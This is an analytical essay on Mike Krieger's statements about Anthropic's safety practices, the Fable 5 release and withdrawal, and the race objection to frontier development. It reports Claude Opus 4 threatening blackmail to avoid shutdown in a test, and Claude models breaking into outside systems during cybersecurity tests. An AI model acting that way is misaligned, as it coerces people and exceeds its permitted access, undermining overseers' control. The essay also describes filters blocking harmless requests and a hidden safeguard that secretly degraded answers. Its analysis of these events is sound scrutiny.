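Almost everything Krieger is known to have said about safety comes from interviews. Articles and aggregators that copy posts from X seem to have preserved no @mikeyk posts about model safeguards, restricted releases or the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026. They also have no post from him about "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development. He may still have posted about all of these, since Digg's topic counts have no safety label and reporters rarely copy replies.

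### Safety tests and release dates

Krieger explained how safety work affects launches in The Verge's *Anthropic's Mike Krieger wants to build AI products* (2024), a podcast interview he gave a few months after joining Anthropic. He likes to release products early, and he thinks Instagram's survival depended on some decisions to ship a week sooner. His example of a fast release at Anthropic was Golden Gate Claude. In his second week, the company's researchers published a paper describing a feature inside a Claude model. Amplifying that feature made the model respond as if it were the Golden Gate Bridge. A colleague suggested letting the public try the modified model, and it was on the website about 24 hours later.

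During those 24 hours the team also ran safety tests for harms specific to this version and, because the bridge is associated with suicides, made sure the model would not steer anyone towards it. Krieger said one day was enough only because the model derived from an existing one. New models take longer, and Anthropic has to check them against its responsible scaling policy, which sets safeguards according to how dangerous a model's abilities are. He admitted he felt impatient about this, but said his colleagues did not see the checks as an obstacle: "that's why this company exists".

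He also recalled an early employee telling a staff meeting that it would be a good outcome if Anthropic achieved its mission and failed as a company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since become a public company worth $1 trillion. Its new shareholders are unlikely to share the employee's view. Golden Gate Claude was an easy case anyway, because it was a joke that stayed online for about two days, and Anthropic would have lost very little by testing it for longer.

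In May 2025 Krieger had to explain a more worrying result. Anthropic's testers had given Claude Opus 4 fictional company emails showing that the engineer planning to shut it down was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him. In The New York Times' *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025), Krieger called such behaviours "bugs rather than features" and said safety tests exist to find them. Anthropic can then train the model further, add classifiers that catch the behaviour, or withhold the tools the model would need. He suspected that other companies' large models would behave similarly.

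It is better to find a fault in a test than in a customer's mailbox, provided the test stays contained. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress, the company blamed the misconfiguration and said the incidents did not point to misaligned goals in the models. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back.

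Krieger also explained in the 2025 interview why he thought AI needed stricter checks than social media. Instagram's worst problems, such as bullying and pressure over body image, came with scale, and a team watching ten early users would hardly have seen them. With AI, a single user who got help making a biological weapon could do serious harm. Suppose 100 million people use a model and ten of them want that help. If a filter stopped nine of them, the one it missed would barely show up in any usage report, but that person would still get the help.

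He also thought Anthropic should treat milder harms, such as over-reliance on AI, as risks. He suggested a family plan in which Claude could warn parents about a worrying pattern without showing them their teenager's chats.

### The case for releasing a Mythos-class model

A year later, in his May 2026 interview with Sources, Krieger rejected the idea that Anthropic was "sandbagging" its Mythos model, or holding it back, for safety reasons. He said the view inside the company was that "we should be able to release a Mythos-class model safely", and he called it bad that this had not happened yet. Here he was reporting what people at Anthropic believed and adding a judgment about the delay. He did not set out the steps between the two, but the argument seems to run like this:

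1. A Mythos-class model can do useful work, so people who cannot use it lose something.
2. Anthropic can build safeguards that reduce the risk of a release to an acceptable level.
3. If the model is still unreleased, Anthropic has not finished building them.
4. The delay is therefore a failure to finish safety work, and Anthropic should not treat it as an achievement.

Krieger gave examples of how useful the model was in Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*, recorded the day before Fable 5 came out. He said he had used Mythos-class models since about March. He would give one a complex task at bedtime, and it usually finished by around 2 a.m. A colleague in sales, who did not start out technical, had spent months building a tool for her own work and was now giving it to her whole department.

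The claim about safeguards is harder to support. Krieger's own reasoning about biological weapons implies that a release can go well for nearly everyone and still be unsafe. "Safely" therefore needs a standard, such as how many determined attackers get past the safeguards in an outside test, and he did not give one.

The argument also assumes that a delay helps only by giving Anthropic time to work, but other people have safety work to finish too. If the model can find a flaw in a hospital's software and the supplier needs six weeks to fix it, delaying the public release by six weeks protects the hospital even if Anthropic's own safeguards are ready.

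Krieger's statement covered only public release, but a model can also do harm inside the company. He and his colleagues were already letting these models work unsupervised for hours with access to Anthropic's internal systems. The Every interview covered price, workflows and checking Claude's code, but neither the host nor Krieger brought up safeguards.

### Fable 5's release, withdrawal and return

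Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails. The main guardrails were classifiers that flagged requests in a few areas, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists as cybersecurity, research biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests.

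Customers therefore got a Mythos-class model for most work and a weaker one where Anthropic thought the danger was greatest. This supports a narrower version of Krieger's claim, that Anthropic had found a way to offer much of the model's value while withholding some of its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic had not shown that it could safely offer all of the model's abilities. The filters also caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable handed the question "What is protein?" to Opus 4.8, then answered it normally the next day.

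Anthropic had also added a hidden safeguard for requests for help developing advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about three in 10,000 requests, according to the system card that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the release. Users were angry because they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. In response, Anthropic said that evening that it would instead send these requests openly to Opus 4.8.

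Anthropic's apology, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, bears on Krieger's argument because treating delay as bad had, in this case, led to a worse safeguard. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It chose an invisible one to release Fable 5 quickly, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff". The apology doesn't show that Anthropic rushed the filters for hacking and biology, which were visible from the start.

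On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outside experts doubted the technical case. *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Meta, called Mythos the best public model at finding bugs but said it was not unprecedented. He thought the breakthrough had come a year earlier with Opus 4 and GPT-5.

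The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *AI:AM #3* relayed an account from a security researcher who had read the outside paper that prompted the order. By this account, the test was to plant flaws in some code and ask Fable to fix them, and the paper then presented the fixes as a problem with the guardrails. Programmers want a model to fix flaws. The same skill can help an attacker who has somebody else's code, so the test had some relevance to safety, but it did not show that Fable was more dangerous than the models already on sale.

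Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A reader commenting under Marcus's *Next-token predictors simply aren‘t built for safety* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the U.S. government" to address the risks. Those steps could mean better safeguards, but they aren't described in the quotation.

The withdrawal and return don't show whether Krieger was right, because the government could have withdrawn a safe model on weak evidence or restored an unsafe one after a negotiation. Three days without a known disaster are also too few to test a safeguard against rare, determined attackers. A better test would be to give skilled outsiders several weeks to try to get dangerous help from Fable 5, then publish how often they succeeded and how often the filters blocked harmless questions.

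### Are the warnings marketing?

Krieger spoke at a conference in San Francisco on 18 June, while the models were still off the market. According to Kantrowitz's summary, he insisted that Anthropic's safety warnings were material and not marketing. According to the recording's description (Big Technology, 2026), Stamos told the same audience that the recall made "no technical sense".

He was responding to a charge of scare-mongering that had some evidence behind it. In April Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and two months later it was selling a version guarded by filters. Stratechery expresses sympathy for people who see this as scare-mongering. But the events are equally consistent with Anthropic having meant the warning and then built the filters.

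The warnings may also have cost the company sales. *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges Fable's hacking ability comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and suggests that the government may have punished Anthropic for warning about its own models. If so, the warnings were bad marketing that June, though they could still have been meant as marketing.

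Former Anthropic employees, who no longer have a Claude product to sell, offer Krieger stronger support. According to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 in an X post that drew 159 million views and made the risk of human extinction a mainstream subject. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person.

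Both men had worked on the technology and kept warning about it after they left, so marketing is a poor explanation for their fears. But their support is awkward for Krieger, because Benton also thinks competition makes every leading AI company, including Anthropic, spend too little on safety.

### The race objection and Amodei's reply

Benton's point about competition leads to the most serious objection to Anthropic's strategy, which Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, made in a letter in late 2026. If a company believes it can make AI safe only by working at the frontier, it has to keep up with its fastest rival, and its own progress pushes that rival to go faster.

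Suppose two companies each want three months to test a new model, and each thinks the other is two months behind. Each expects to lose its lead if it finishes the tests, so both stop after less than two months. Both may sincerely want to be careful, but they would have tested longer if they had been willing to come second.

In May, Krieger said only that Anthropic should be able to release the model safely and that not having done so was bad. He did not say that Anthropic needed to lead. That claim comes from the company, which commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the comment in a list of nine complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces. The list also covers deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

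Two of Calvin's complaints bear more directly on Krieger's 2024 account, in which release dates depended on the responsible scaling policy. Calvin says the policy's third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. He also says Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that sets no binding rules for models it uses internally. Krieger and his colleagues used Mythos-class models internally for months before the release. If Calvin is right, Anthropic may still run the tests Krieger described, but it is no longer committed to waiting if the results are bad.

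Amodei, the chief executive, answered Calvin at length on X in October. He defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and called the computing deals ordinary business. He also accepted that the company could have handled the letter to Congress and the "second place" comment better. He mainly argued that Anthropic pursues a "race to the top", raising the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

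As evidence of good faith, Krieger listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, the delay to Mythos, and support for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. These decisions make it hard to argue that Anthropic cares only about sales. Mowshowitz accepts that they came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

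Some of the examples answer the race objection better than others. Holding back a model for months gives rivals time to catch up, but a law such as SB 53 binds them too, so nobody gains by ignoring it. The most damaging item on Calvin's list may therefore be the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing none. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better as well.

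Amodei and Krieger also describe the Mythos delay differently. Amodei counted it among Anthropic's sacrifices for safety, while Krieger had called it bad in May and denied that the company was holding the model back for safety reasons. They could both be right that the delay had drawbacks. But if Anthropic waited because its safeguards weren't ready, as Krieger's argument implies, it was holding the model back for safety, and Amodei's description is more accurate.
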